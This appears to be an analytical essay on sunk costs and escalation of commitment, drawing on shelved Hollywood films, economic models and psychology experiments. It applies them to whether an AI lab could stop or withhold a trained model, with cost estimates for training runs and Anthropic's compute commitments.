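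Lang warns against reading such totals as profit, because cinemas keep a share of ticket sales and Ketchup also had to pay for marketing and distribution. If cinemas kept half of the $126 million, about $63 million was left for Ketchup and the foreign distributors. Subtracting the $50 million purchase price leaves about $13 million to cover marketing worldwide, so the film may well not have made a profit from cinemas alone. Coyle quotes a box-office analyst who expected it to recoup its cost through later home viewing.

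Warner's original decision to shelve the film looks poor on financial grounds, since the studio eventually received $50 million for it. But the box office in 2026 is weak evidence of what Warner would have earned in 2023, because the attempt to shelve the film made it famous and Ketchup built its advertising around the story.

### What the write-off was worth

A write-off is a deduction from taxable income, so it saves only the tax on that income, though reports about these films often make it sound like a refund. Hetzner describes the $30 million for *Coyote vs. Acme* as taxable losses. At the American federal rate of 21%, a $30 million deduction saves $6.3 million. If Warner had deducted the whole $70 million, it would have saved $14.7 million. Deducting all of *Batgirl*'s $90 million would save $18.9 million. State taxes would add a little to these savings, and the company needs enough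 taxable profit to use the deduction.

A studio can also deduct the cost of a film it releases, but it normally does so gradually, as the film earns money. Abandoning the film brings the deduction forward. The tax advantage of shelving is therefore mostly that the saving comes sooner, which is worth less than the saving itself.

Tax alone is a poor explanation for the shelving of *Coyote vs. Acme*. A saving of $6.3 million is much less than Warner would have made from a $50 million sale, even after tax on the sale. Warner may not have expected anyone to pay that much, and it may also have wanted to record the losses while investors were still attributing such losses to the merger. Tax probably mattered more to the timing and to the decision not to put the films quietly on HBO Max. Streaming them would have cost fairly little, but a company can't easily claim to have abandoned a film it is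 still using.

### The second block of spending

Releasing a film is a separate decision from finishing it, because the owner of a finished film can still avoid almost all of the spending on release. The film's budget covers making it, while advertising it and getting it into cinemas can cost nearly as much again.

The owner should release the film if the receipts it expects are greater than the cost of releasing it plus whatever the film would bring in otherwise, for example from a sale. The production cost, being sunk, does not come into this. Suppose a film cost $70 million to make and would cost another $40 million to release, and nobody wants to buy it. Leaving out tax:

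| Expected receipts | Gain from releasing it, counted from today | Final result if released | Final result if shelved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | $80 million | $10 million profit | $70 million loss |
| $60 million | $20 million | $50 million loss | $70 million loss |
| $30 million | $10 million loss | $80 million loss | $70 million loss |

As the second row shows, a film can be certain to lose money overall and still be worth releasing, because its receipts only have to exceed the $40 million. This is why cinemas show so many flops. Most finished films presumably earn more than that, so a studio that releases nearly everything it makes may be making the right decision each time. The owner should shelve the film in the third row. A buyer offering $50 million would also change the decision in the second row, because selling would beat releasing by $30 million.

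A studio that planned a big cinema release can save tens of millions in release costs by shelving the film. If it planned to put the film on its own streaming service, it saves much less and needs another reason to withhold it, such as tax, a sale or the harm a bad film might do to the studio's other films.

### *Heaven's Gate*

United Artists had the same freedom with *Heaven's Gate* as Warner but made the opposite choice. The director, Michael Cimino, fell behind schedule almost immediately, partly because he filmed so many takes. The studio wanted the film for Christmas 1979 and had reportedly agreed that money spent on meeting that date would not count as going over budget, which gave away much of its control before shooting began. Its executives considered replacing Cimino during the shoot but kept him.

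Estimates of the final production cost range from $32 million to more than $40 million. The higher estimates may include interest and promotion. Even the lowest is more than two and a half times the approved $12 million.

The total doesn't prove that United Artists kept spending just to rescue money it had already lost. Suppose a studio expects a film to earn $40 million. After spending $12 million, it hears that another $10 million will finish the film, which is worth paying. At $22 million it hears the same estimate, and finishing is still worth the money. Each decision can be reasonable on the forecast available, and the studio can still end up with a ruinous bill because the remaining cost isn't falling as it should. But a studio that has heard the same estimate three times should stop believing it, and United Artists is harder to defend on this point.

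*Heaven's Gate* opened in New York on 19 November 1980 at more than three and a half hours long. Critics panned it, and United Artists withdrew it after about a week. The studio then had a finished film and better evidence about it than most studios get before a wide release. It paid for a shorter cut and opened that in around 800 American cinemas the following April.

The film took $3.5 million in total. If cinemas kept half, the studio got back about $1.75 million, roughly 5% of the production cost. The copies and advertising for 800 cinemas probably cost more than that, which would mean the second release added to the loss. United Artists could have left the film on the shelf. Perhaps it hoped that a shorter version would rescue its reputation and recover some of the money. It may also have been too proud to accept that the most expensive thing it had made was worth nothing, but we can't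 tell from the figures whether pride or a bad forecast led to the second release.

### Lock-in to completion and lock-in to release

These films involve two kinds of lock-in, and a film can have a lot of one and little of the other. *Lock-in to completion* is whatever makes it costly to stop before a film is finished, and *lock-in to release* is whatever makes it costly to keep a finished film from the public.

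A film is most firmly committed to completion when several parties have paid for it and a guarantor backs it. The arrangement can still fail if an actor can't be replaced or a backer runs out of money. Even then, as with a shoot in Spain in 2000, investors may have had little reason to withdraw early because they were insured. A studio that pays for a film alone usually has enough reason to finish it, because unfinished films sell poorly, but Warner shelved *Batgirl* after shooting had finished.

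Lock-in to release is weaker, particularly where one owner controls the film. Warner needed nobody's agreement to shelve *Coyote vs. Acme*, and no contract forced it to change course. The pressure to do so came from the public and from filmmakers it wanted to work with again. That pressure depended on people knowing the film existed and was good, which seems to be why its makers arranged private screenings for journalists and influential people in the industry. *Batgirl* had no such campaign, or at least not one that worked.

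Independent films may be harder to shelve, because a producer can negotiate a promise from the distributor to open the film in a certain number of cinemas. Without such a promise, a distributor that has paid for a film is in much the same position as Warner, since its payment is sunk but it can still avoid the cost of marketing.

These three films show that a company can spend $70 million or $90 million on a film and then decide, for its own reasons, not to release it. An AI lab is usually in Warner's position, because it is the sole owner of what it has made. Three films from one indebted company are too few to show how often owners withhold what they have made, but it is probably uncommon for big studio films, since so many of them fit the second row of the table.

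## When finishing is the right decision, and when it is an error

A half-made film can be worth finishing even if it is certain to lose money, for the same reason that a finished flop can be worth releasing. Whoever decides should compare what happens from today if the work goes on with what happens if it stops. This takes three numbers: V, which is what the project will bring in once it is finished, the remaining cost R, and the stopping value S. Finishing is the right decision if

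V − R ≥ S

The amount already spent appears nowhere, because it is gone in either case.

### A film worth finishing at a $9 million loss

Suppose a film has a budget of $20 million. Stopping it would cost $3 million in cancellations, mostly pay-or-play fees, and there is nothing to resell, so S is −$3 million. On the first day of shooting the producer expects receipts of $18 million. This is already a bad film to be making, but going ahead should lose $2 million and cancelling would lose $3 million, so the producer goes ahead. (Presumably the forecast was better when the actors signed.)

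Halfway through, the production has spent $12 million and needs another $8 million, and forecast revenue has dropped to $11 million. From here, finishing will bring in $3 million more than it costs, while stopping will cost another $3 million. Finishing is therefore better by $6 million, although the film will lose $9 million overall, compared with $15 million if it is abandoned.

As R falls, so do the receipts needed to justify finishing:

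| Point in the production | Already spent | R | S | Lowest receipts that justify finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of shooting | $0 | $20 million | −$3 million | $17 million |
| A few weeks in | $6 million | $14 million | −$3 million | $11 million |
| Halfway | $12 million | $8 million | −$3 million | $5 million |
| Final weeks of editing | $18 million | $2 million | −$1 million | $1 million |

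The last column is R + S. Stopping costs less in the final weeks because the producer has already paid most of the cast. On the first day, the producer should cancel if the forecast drops by much more than $1 million. Halfway through, the forecast would have to fall below $5 million to justify cancelling, and in the final weeks hardly any news would be bad enough.

A producer who follows the rule perfectly will therefore abandon films early or not at all, so continuing with a film does not by itself prove that the producer has committed a fallacy.

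A better test is whether another producer would pay $8 million to finish the half-made film if they were given it for free, along with responsibility for any cancellation fees. If not, the first producer probably shouldn't either. Another warning sign is a remaining cost that doesn't fall, as on *Heaven's Gate*, while the people in charge keep believing it is about to.

V is the weakest part of the rule because it is a forecast, often made by people who want to carry on. It also includes only the decision-maker's own gains and losses. This matters little for most films, but a lab could apply the rule correctly and still release a model that harms other people, if nobody makes the lab pay for the harm.

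### Waiting before an irreversible step

Waiting to learn more is often an alternative to finishing or stopping. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue that waiting is itself valuable when an outlay is irreversible and its results are uncertain. Someone who invests now gives up the chance to use later information in the decision, so the investment has to do better than break even.

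For example, a distributor can release a finished film for $10 million, and receipts are equally likely to be $20 million or $4 million. The average is $12 million, so releasing it now should gain $2 million. But if test screenings costing $500,000 would reveal which amount the film will earn, the distributor could release it only if the answer is $20 million. That would gain $10 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $4.5 million on average after paying for the screenings. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $2.5 million. If the lower amount were $11 million, the screenings would be pointless, because the distributor would release the film either way.

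A lab with a trained model and an unfinished safety evaluation is in a similar position, though its delay may be much more expensive. The results are worth waiting for unless the lab would release the same model with the same safeguards regardless.

Sometimes a firm has to continue a project to find out what it will cost. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), which uses the building of nuclear power plants in the 1980s as its example, separates two kinds of uncertainty. A firm can follow the prices of labour and materials from outside a project, but it learns how much time and effort the project will take only by working on it.

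Suppose a project will be worth $10 million when finished. Finishing it will cost either $6 million or $18 million, with equal odds, and stopping costs nothing. The average remaining cost is $12 million, so by the simple rule the owner should stop. But if the first $2 million of work will reveal the true cost, the owner should do that work before deciding. Half the time the owner will finish and gain $4 million, and the other half the owner will stop and lose $2 million, for an average gain of $1 million.

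If further work will show whether a project is worth finishing, that is a good reason to continue even when the project looks likely to fail. The reason is suspiciously convenient, though, because almost any team can promise that next month's work will settle the question.

### Funders who can't refuse the second payment

A funder can make the right decision at every stage and still pay for projects it should never have started. Economists call this a *soft budget constraint*, a term János Kornai coined to describe socialist firms that could expect the state to rescue them.

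Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modeled the problem in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). In their model, a lender can't tell good projects from bad ones at the start, and the bad ones need a second loan. Suppose a bad project needs $10 million at first and another $6 million later, then returns $9 million. A lender who knew this would refuse it. But once the first $10 million is spent, the lender can either close the project and recover $1 million or pay another $6 million and get $9 million back. Continuing is better by $2 million, so the lender pays. People with bad projects apply because they can predict this.

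The lender would be better off if it could credibly refuse to lend again. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that having many small lenders helps. If the first lender can't afford the second loan, it has to bring in another lender, who will take much of the benefit of rescuing the project. The first lender then has less reason to monitor the project closely. This makes the rescue less profitable, so people with bad projects are less likely to apply.

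When Coppola told Spike Lee to get the movie company pregnant, he was recommending that Lee exploit a soft budget. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive with much the same plan. He wanted to get more plants under construction without the anti-nuclear movement noticing, because once the steel and concrete were in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, which seems too quick, since it may well be right to finish a half-built power plant that nobody should have started. But by then the opponents have lost their chance to object when it would have made a difference.

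A lab that funds its own training runs resembles the single large lender. No outside financier can stop the second payment by refusing to fund it, unless the lab has to raise more money.

### When past spending is relevant

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that sensible people often have reason to take past spending into account. One reason is reputation, since directors and co-financiers may demand more protection from a studio that has abandoned half-made films. Past spending can also indicate, for example, how close a project is to completion, and someone who has spent most of their money may be unable to afford the alternatives.

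These reasons fit within the rule. If stopping damages a reputation, that lowers S, and better information changes the estimates of V and R. But in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a reputation for always finishing attracts people with bad projects.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a survey essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, goes further and argues that many supposed sunk-cost errors aren't errors, and that the convincing cases mostly involve organisations and probably have causes other than individual psychology. Famous disasters are therefore hard to attribute to the fallacy, because reputation, hidden information and bad forecasts also affected the decisions. Experiments can remove some of these complications.

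### The aircraft and the theatre tickets

Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that has invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and far more economical. Forty-one of the students said the company should spend the last 10% of its research money on finishing its plane. When the researchers asked another 60 students whether to spend $1 million on starting such a project against the same competitor, only 10 said yes.

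The second group may have thought that a $1 million plane would be bad. Arkes and Blumer therefore repeated the question with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 said yes. But this comparison isn't quite fair either, because the first group could get a finished $10 million plane for another $1 million, and nobody without a sunk cost was offered that. A fairer comparison would offer students somebody else's nearly finished plane and ask whether to pay the last $1 million. Still, V is presumably low because a better plane is already on the market, and 85% is a large share of students to choose to build a plane that few customers would buy.

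In a follow-up, the researchers asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already invested estimated 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who hadn't. This may be more worrying than the main result, because someone whose forecasts rise with their spending can follow the V − R rule and still make the mistake.

Their other well-known experiment used real money. The Ohio University theatre sold season tickets to 60 people, randomly assigning each to pay the normal price of $15, get $2 off, or get $7 off. The researchers left out six people who had bought as couples and counted the tickets everyone else used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

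This is fairly weak evidence that sunk costs influence real behaviour, though people often cite it as proof. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were significant only on a one-sided test. A $7 discount also had the same effect as a $2 one, which is odd. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, add that a higher price may have led buyers to expect better plays.

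Studying economics didn't seem to help people ignore sunk costs. Arkes and Blumer asked three groups of students which ski trip they would take if they had already paid for both, a $100 trip or a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. About a third of each group chose the $100 trip, even in the group that had studied sunk costs that semester and answered the question in an economics class.

### Personal responsibility

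*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course because one has already invested in it or is responsible for it. Research on it largely began with *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which business students played an executive dividing a company's research money. Some made the first investment themselves, while others inherited it from a predecessor. All of them then learned how it had turned out and decided how much more to invest. Students who had made the first investment themselves put in more money if it had failed than if it had succeeded.

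If this is right, the worst person to judge a troubled project is whoever approved it. But later attempts to repeat the result give only mixed support. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tested 365 people and found no escalation, as participants put more money into the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

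Arkes and Blumer's evidence on personal involvement is also mixed. When they described the airline in the third person, 64% of students (37 of 58) still wanted to finish the plane. This was less than the 85% among students who imagined running the company themselves, but far more than the 5% (2 of 37) who wanted an uninvolved company to start one. In the ski-trip question, whether the students had paid for the trips or won them made no significant difference.

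### Nearly finished, or expensive so far?

In the aircraft question, the company that has spent the most is also the closest to finishing. *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions* (Conlon and Garland, 1993) tested the effects of spending and completion separately. Its first experiment asked 582 business students how likely they were to authorise the next $1 million of a $10 million project to hide submarines from sonar, varying how much of the budget was spent and how much of the work was done. The average likelihood rose from 60% when the project was 10% complete to 72% when it was 90% complete. The amount already spent had no significant effect.

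Their second experiment returned to the radar-proof plane with 226 students, and produced these average likelihoods of spending the next million:

| Already spent | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | 59% |
| $9 million | 39% | 58% |

The students cared about completion and apparently not at all about the money. It made no difference whether the story cast them as the people who had approved the original investment or as newly arrived consultants, though Conlon and Garland doubt that a short written story made anyone feel very responsible.

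Preferring nearly finished projects is partly sensible, since they should have a lower R. But Conlon and Garland suggest that people make finishing their goal in place of making money, which they consider no more rational than honouring sunk costs. The table partly supports them. If $1 million has paid for 10% of the work, the rest should cost about $9 million at the same rate. If $9 million has paid for only 10%, the rest should cost about $81 million. Anyone estimating R ought to find the second project much less attractive, but the students rated the two almost equally. Some may have assumed that finishing would cost only what was left in the budget, but many seem to have responded to the percentage itself.

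*Too Close to Quit* (Garland and Conlon, 1998) found the same effect beyond undergraduates, in experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students, and again did not find the usual sunk-cost effect.

If sunk cost were the main influence, the danger of a lab releasing a model it should hold back would grow with the computing bill. If being close to completion matters more, a cheap model that is almost ready could be as hard to hold back as an expensive one. In either case, a safety evaluation near the end of development comes at a bad time, because the lab has paid most of the bill and the model looks nearly finished.

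People may also be more willing to conceal bad news about a project when it is nearly finished. *The Consequences of Completion* reports three studies that found this link. Safety evaluations depend on people reporting bad news, so concealing it could do more damage than a few unwise payments.

### How large is the effect?

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call moderate. It was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project. The difference was not statistically significant.

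These averages probably overstate what happens in a company. Most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, and only three samples contained non-students familiar with economic decisions. Roth and colleagues also warn that many project studies capture other influences along with sunk cost. One likely influence is the completion effect.

*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* found a large effect across 20 experiments, and a stronger one when the project involved information technology. This may not hold for training runs, because a student imagining a software project is in a very different position from a lab's leadership. The scenarios may also measure the effect poorly. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) tested well-known scenarios on 395 people and found that they don't reliably measure the same thing.

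The sunk cost effect often shrinks when people make choices with real stakes instead of imagining them. *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues, 2007) describes a computer game in which players dug for treasure on an island and could pay to sail to another. A player who fell for the fallacy would stay longer on an island that had cost more to reach. The researchers varied eleven features of the game to bring this out, but still found a surprisingly small effect.

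*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) reports an experiment that more closely resembles a film or a training run, because participants made an initial investment and then decided whether to pay more to continue. They showed no standard sunk-cost bias and, if anything, were less committed when the initial cost was higher.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran one of the larger tests. They charged 1,806 people $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a counting task, and explained the possible prices beforehand so that people wouldn't take a high price as a sign of a better task. People charged $2 more continued for about 1.1 minutes longer, in a task that lasted 14 minutes on average. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations, less than a fifth of Roth and colleagues' average, and it narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis.

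The same researchers then made YouTube users wait longer before they could skip an advertisement. Contrary to what the sunk-cost effect predicts, the users did not watch more of the video overall, partly because more of them left before it started. Field studies of water purifiers, mosquito nets and school tutorials had also found no evidence that people use things more when they have paid more for them, although a field study in Ecuador found better attendance at schools where families had to pay for uniforms.

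Money already spent seems to have a real but small effect on whether people continue, and being close to the end seems to have a stronger one. Most of the newer tests concern people using things they have bought, so they are weaker evidence about executives with a failing project. But they are a reason not to assume that a lab will find it psychologically impossible to shelve a model it has spent a billion dollars on.

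### Where escalation is likeliest

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined more than 35 years of research on why people escalate and compared the competing theories. *The psychology of project termination*, a paper from the Project Management Institute, notes that researchers had concentrated on sunk cost, the need to justify oneself, and project completion. Taking these studies together with the experiments above, escalation is likeliest when:

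- the project looks nearly finished. This has the most consistent support.
- a long time has passed since the first investment. Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect grows with time in projects, whereas people gradually forget what they paid for a ticket.
- stopping would look like an admission of waste. Arkes and Blumer think this is the main motive, and point out that people dislike a certain loss more than a gamble that might avoid it.
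- the person deciding also approved the project, though the failed replications make this less certain than textbooks suggest.

A lab deciding whether to release a trained model meets the first and last conditions, and often the second. Whether it meets the third depends on what else it can do with the model, because a lab that uses an unreleased model internally doesn't have to admit that it wasted anything.

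However, *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which past investment influenced people less when continuing would hurt someone else. This is encouraging for AI safety, but the harm was stated in the story that participants read. A lab that hasn't finished its evaluation may not know whether continuing would cause harm, and people who want to continue can easily read "we have found no danger" as "there is no danger".

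### Remedies that researchers have tested

Teaching people about sunk costs doesn't do much to reduce their effect on decisions. Roth and colleagues found that the effect was not significantly smaller among people with a business background, and the economics class's answers to the ski-trip question agree with this.

Showing people what else they could do with the money looks more promising. Roth and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which information about alternatives reduced escalation. Conlon and Garland recommend that companies routinely require managers to consider other uses of the funds, and that they tell managers at each stage what withdrawing would cost and what they could salvage. That requires an up-to-date estimate of S. Film guarantors already demand a weekly estimate of R, but an estimate of S is just as necessary to the decision and probably much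 rarer.

Another approach is to decide in advance when to reconsider. Doerflinger (2017) had participants make a specific plan to stop and think at a critical point. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, this made people less likely to stick with a failing course. Making such a plan takes almost no effort, and it suits a project with natural stages. It is less clear whether the plan still works when the critical point arrives six months later and a competitor has just released something.

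The evidence that accountability helps is weaker. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies, including holding people accountable for how they reach a decision rather than for its outcome. *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2021) followed the original materials as closely as possible and didn't reproduce the effects. A second experiment used stronger accountability, but a catalogue of replications still records the attempt as a failure.

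The most common recommendation is to give the stopping decision to someone who did not start the project. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation instead of a classroom in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, and found conditional support. They found no support for another recommendation, reducing the risk that comes with failure. In 2022, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt ran two experiments on changing who is responsible, with mixed results according to the same catalogue.

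A newcomer isn't necessarily impartial. Hamzagic and colleagues found that people honour other people's sunk costs as well as their own. *Vicarious Entrapment* found that a second decision-maker who feels a psychological connection to the first may keep investing to justify the first one's choice. Replacing the decision-maker also doesn't weaken the completion effect, which was just as strong among Conlon and Garland's imaginary consultants. A lab would therefore probably benefit from giving the release decision to people who didn't help approve the training run, but less so if they were the approvers' friends or if the first thing they heard was that the model was 90% ready.

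## What a lab has committed when a training run begins

A film's budget pays for people and equipment hired to make that film. A training run mostly uses chips that the lab has already rented, often for years, and would pay for anyway. The cost of a run is therefore separate from the total cost of renting the chips, which is far larger.

### The cost of one run

Researchers usually measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable one to price, because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. His count includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter on the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models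 used more than 10²⁶ operations, perhaps three times as many.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, explain how to turn operations into dollars. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 an hour:

- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ per second = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
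- 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

With 25,000 chips, the run would take just under four months.

The 40% is a little above the 15–35% of the maximum that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. With their range and their assumed cost of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the total would be about $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results, uses the chips even less efficiently. If it made up a fifth of the operations and ran at 10% of the maximum, the estimate would rise from $140 million to about $220 million. But newer chips and less precise arithmetic make each operation cheaper.

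The estimate also leaves out staff, data, failed attempts and earlier experiments, which are the biggest omission. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final runs for the models it released took only 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at 12.3% and 22.6%, with wide margins of error. The rest went on work such as trial runs, generating training data and "training models that are never released". So labs routinely train models they never release, although most of these are presumably small experiments, more like screen tests than finished films. The rest would also include any large model that a lab finished but withheld, since Denain and Wu count only released models as final runs.

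Anthropic's figures come from its S-1, the prospectus that an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. The estimated cost of the run is 1.4% of that, or less than three days' spending.

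The $9.7 billion may be too high for research alone. Kahn lists another $2.4 billion for serving customers, which would bring the total to $12.1 billion. But Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that all of Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The first quarter would then have cost more, $6.5 billion, which is hard to believe when Anthropic's computing bill has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If $9.7 billion is the total for both research and serving customers, research took about $7 billion, and the run is still only 2% of that.

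If final runs took a tenth of Anthropic's research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic would have spent $700 million to $970 million on them in six months. That would pay for five to seven runs of this size, or fewer, larger ones. Abandoning one at the last moment would be an unwelcome but affordable loss, as *Batgirl* was for Warner Bros. An independent producer who abandoned a film at the same point would lose nearly everything.

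### What the big totals count

Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in future purchases and leases, mostly for computing and the infrastructure that supports it. That is more than six thousand times the $140 million cost of this run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the total from an amended S-1 dated 10 November. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, which averages $140 million about every seventeen hours. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

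Other reports give totals as low as $542 billion, mostly because they count different things. Forlini's range of $542–567 billion combines $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 with $125–150 billion of contracts starting between 2028 and 2031. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe the $417 billion as future leases of computing and infrastructure. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Parekh's (2026) breakdown of an earlier draft, in the newsletter post *AI*, also reaches $750 billion, but up to $150 billion of that was still under negotiation and so not yet committed.

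Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the total then rose to $895.4 billion in the first amended filing. Part of the increase is probably due to timing, since Anthropic began signing leases around the end of September for data centres that partners will run for it, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years.

Anthropic will own very little of this. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed that hadn't yet started. If the company no longer wants the chips, it can't sell them, but it can use them for other work, sublet them if the contract allows, or pay for them to sit idle.

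### What it would owe without training anything

Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of the cloud money even if it uses little of the capacity. This is much like an actor's pay-or-play fee, except that a lab can use chips reserved for one training run on another, while an actor who has kept two months free for a thriller is of little use to the producer's other projects.

Some contracts are easier to leave. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a July 2026 analysis based on other companies' filings, describes Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side could end on ninety days' notice. Three years of payments would come to $45 billion, but Anthropic could leave for about $3.75 billion. Forlini puts the whole series of SpaceX deals, including later ones, at up to $120.5 billion, and the same exit may not apply to all of them. If SpaceX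 gave notice early in a four-month run on its machines, the lab would have to finish the run somewhere else.

At the other extreme, Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease on a data centre in Kentucky that will not be ready until late 2027 or early 2028.

Flexible computing capacity costs more than long-term capacity. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $5 billion under short-term commitments, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business news item. So about half the bill was for capacity that the company could presumably stop renting fairly soon. Nolan quotes the company as saying that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals, and the company plans to replace it with long-term capacity as that becomes available. This will save money but make it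 harder for the company to cut its bill if it later decides to train less.

Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it much less than it has promised to pay suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move them to multi-year contracts with minimum payments. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, roughly 15% of what it must pay suppliers in the year from September.

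Anthropic has made firm promises to its suppliers without getting any from most of its buyers, whereas an independent film producer finds a buyer before borrowing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic must sign for computing years ahead, when it can only guess at the sales it will support, according to EconoTimes. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said it therefore plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

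Much less is public about OpenAI's contracts. An earlier post by Parekh puts its computing deals at $750 billion. Using accounts that reached the press, Cape Fear Advisors report that OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025 and that it paid about half of this to Microsoft, which owns part of the company. It is unclear how much OpenAI could cancel, or how quickly.

### Investment that arrives in stages

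Investors sometimes hold back part of their money until the lab or a supplier meets a condition. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Amazon has offered a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more.

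As reported, neither condition refers to a training run or to a particular model. A film distributor pays on delivery of one specified film, but Anthropic could meet a revenue target with sales of any model, including one it released last year. It could meet Amazon's condition without training anything. Still, a lab slightly short of a target worth billions of dollars would find it hard to hold back a model it could sell, and this seems a more serious pressure than the cost of the run.

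Borrowing adds to the pressure. Broadcom, which supplies some of the chips, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent on them. The interest is 9%, and Anthropic adds it to the debt instead of paying it in cash. If it compounds annually, each dollar borrowed grows to $1.54 of debt after five years.

These investors can't order the company to release a model. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. An impatient investor's main threat is to refuse to put in more money.

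### Stopping halfway

If a lab begins to doubt the $140 million run when it is half finished, the rule V − R ≥ S applies just as it does to a film. Rent that the lab owes whether it continues or stops doesn't belong in this comparison, because it is effectively sunk even though the lab hasn't paid it yet.

A lab that continues a run gives up the other work the chips could do. If customers or other research teams would use them for work worth $2 per chip-hour, R is $70 million, even though the lab pays out no extra cash. S is then the value of the saved checkpoint alone, because R already counts the freed chips.

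In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool", which it divides among research, model development, customers and its own use (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It also says there that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software to assign work among several makes of chip at different cloud providers.

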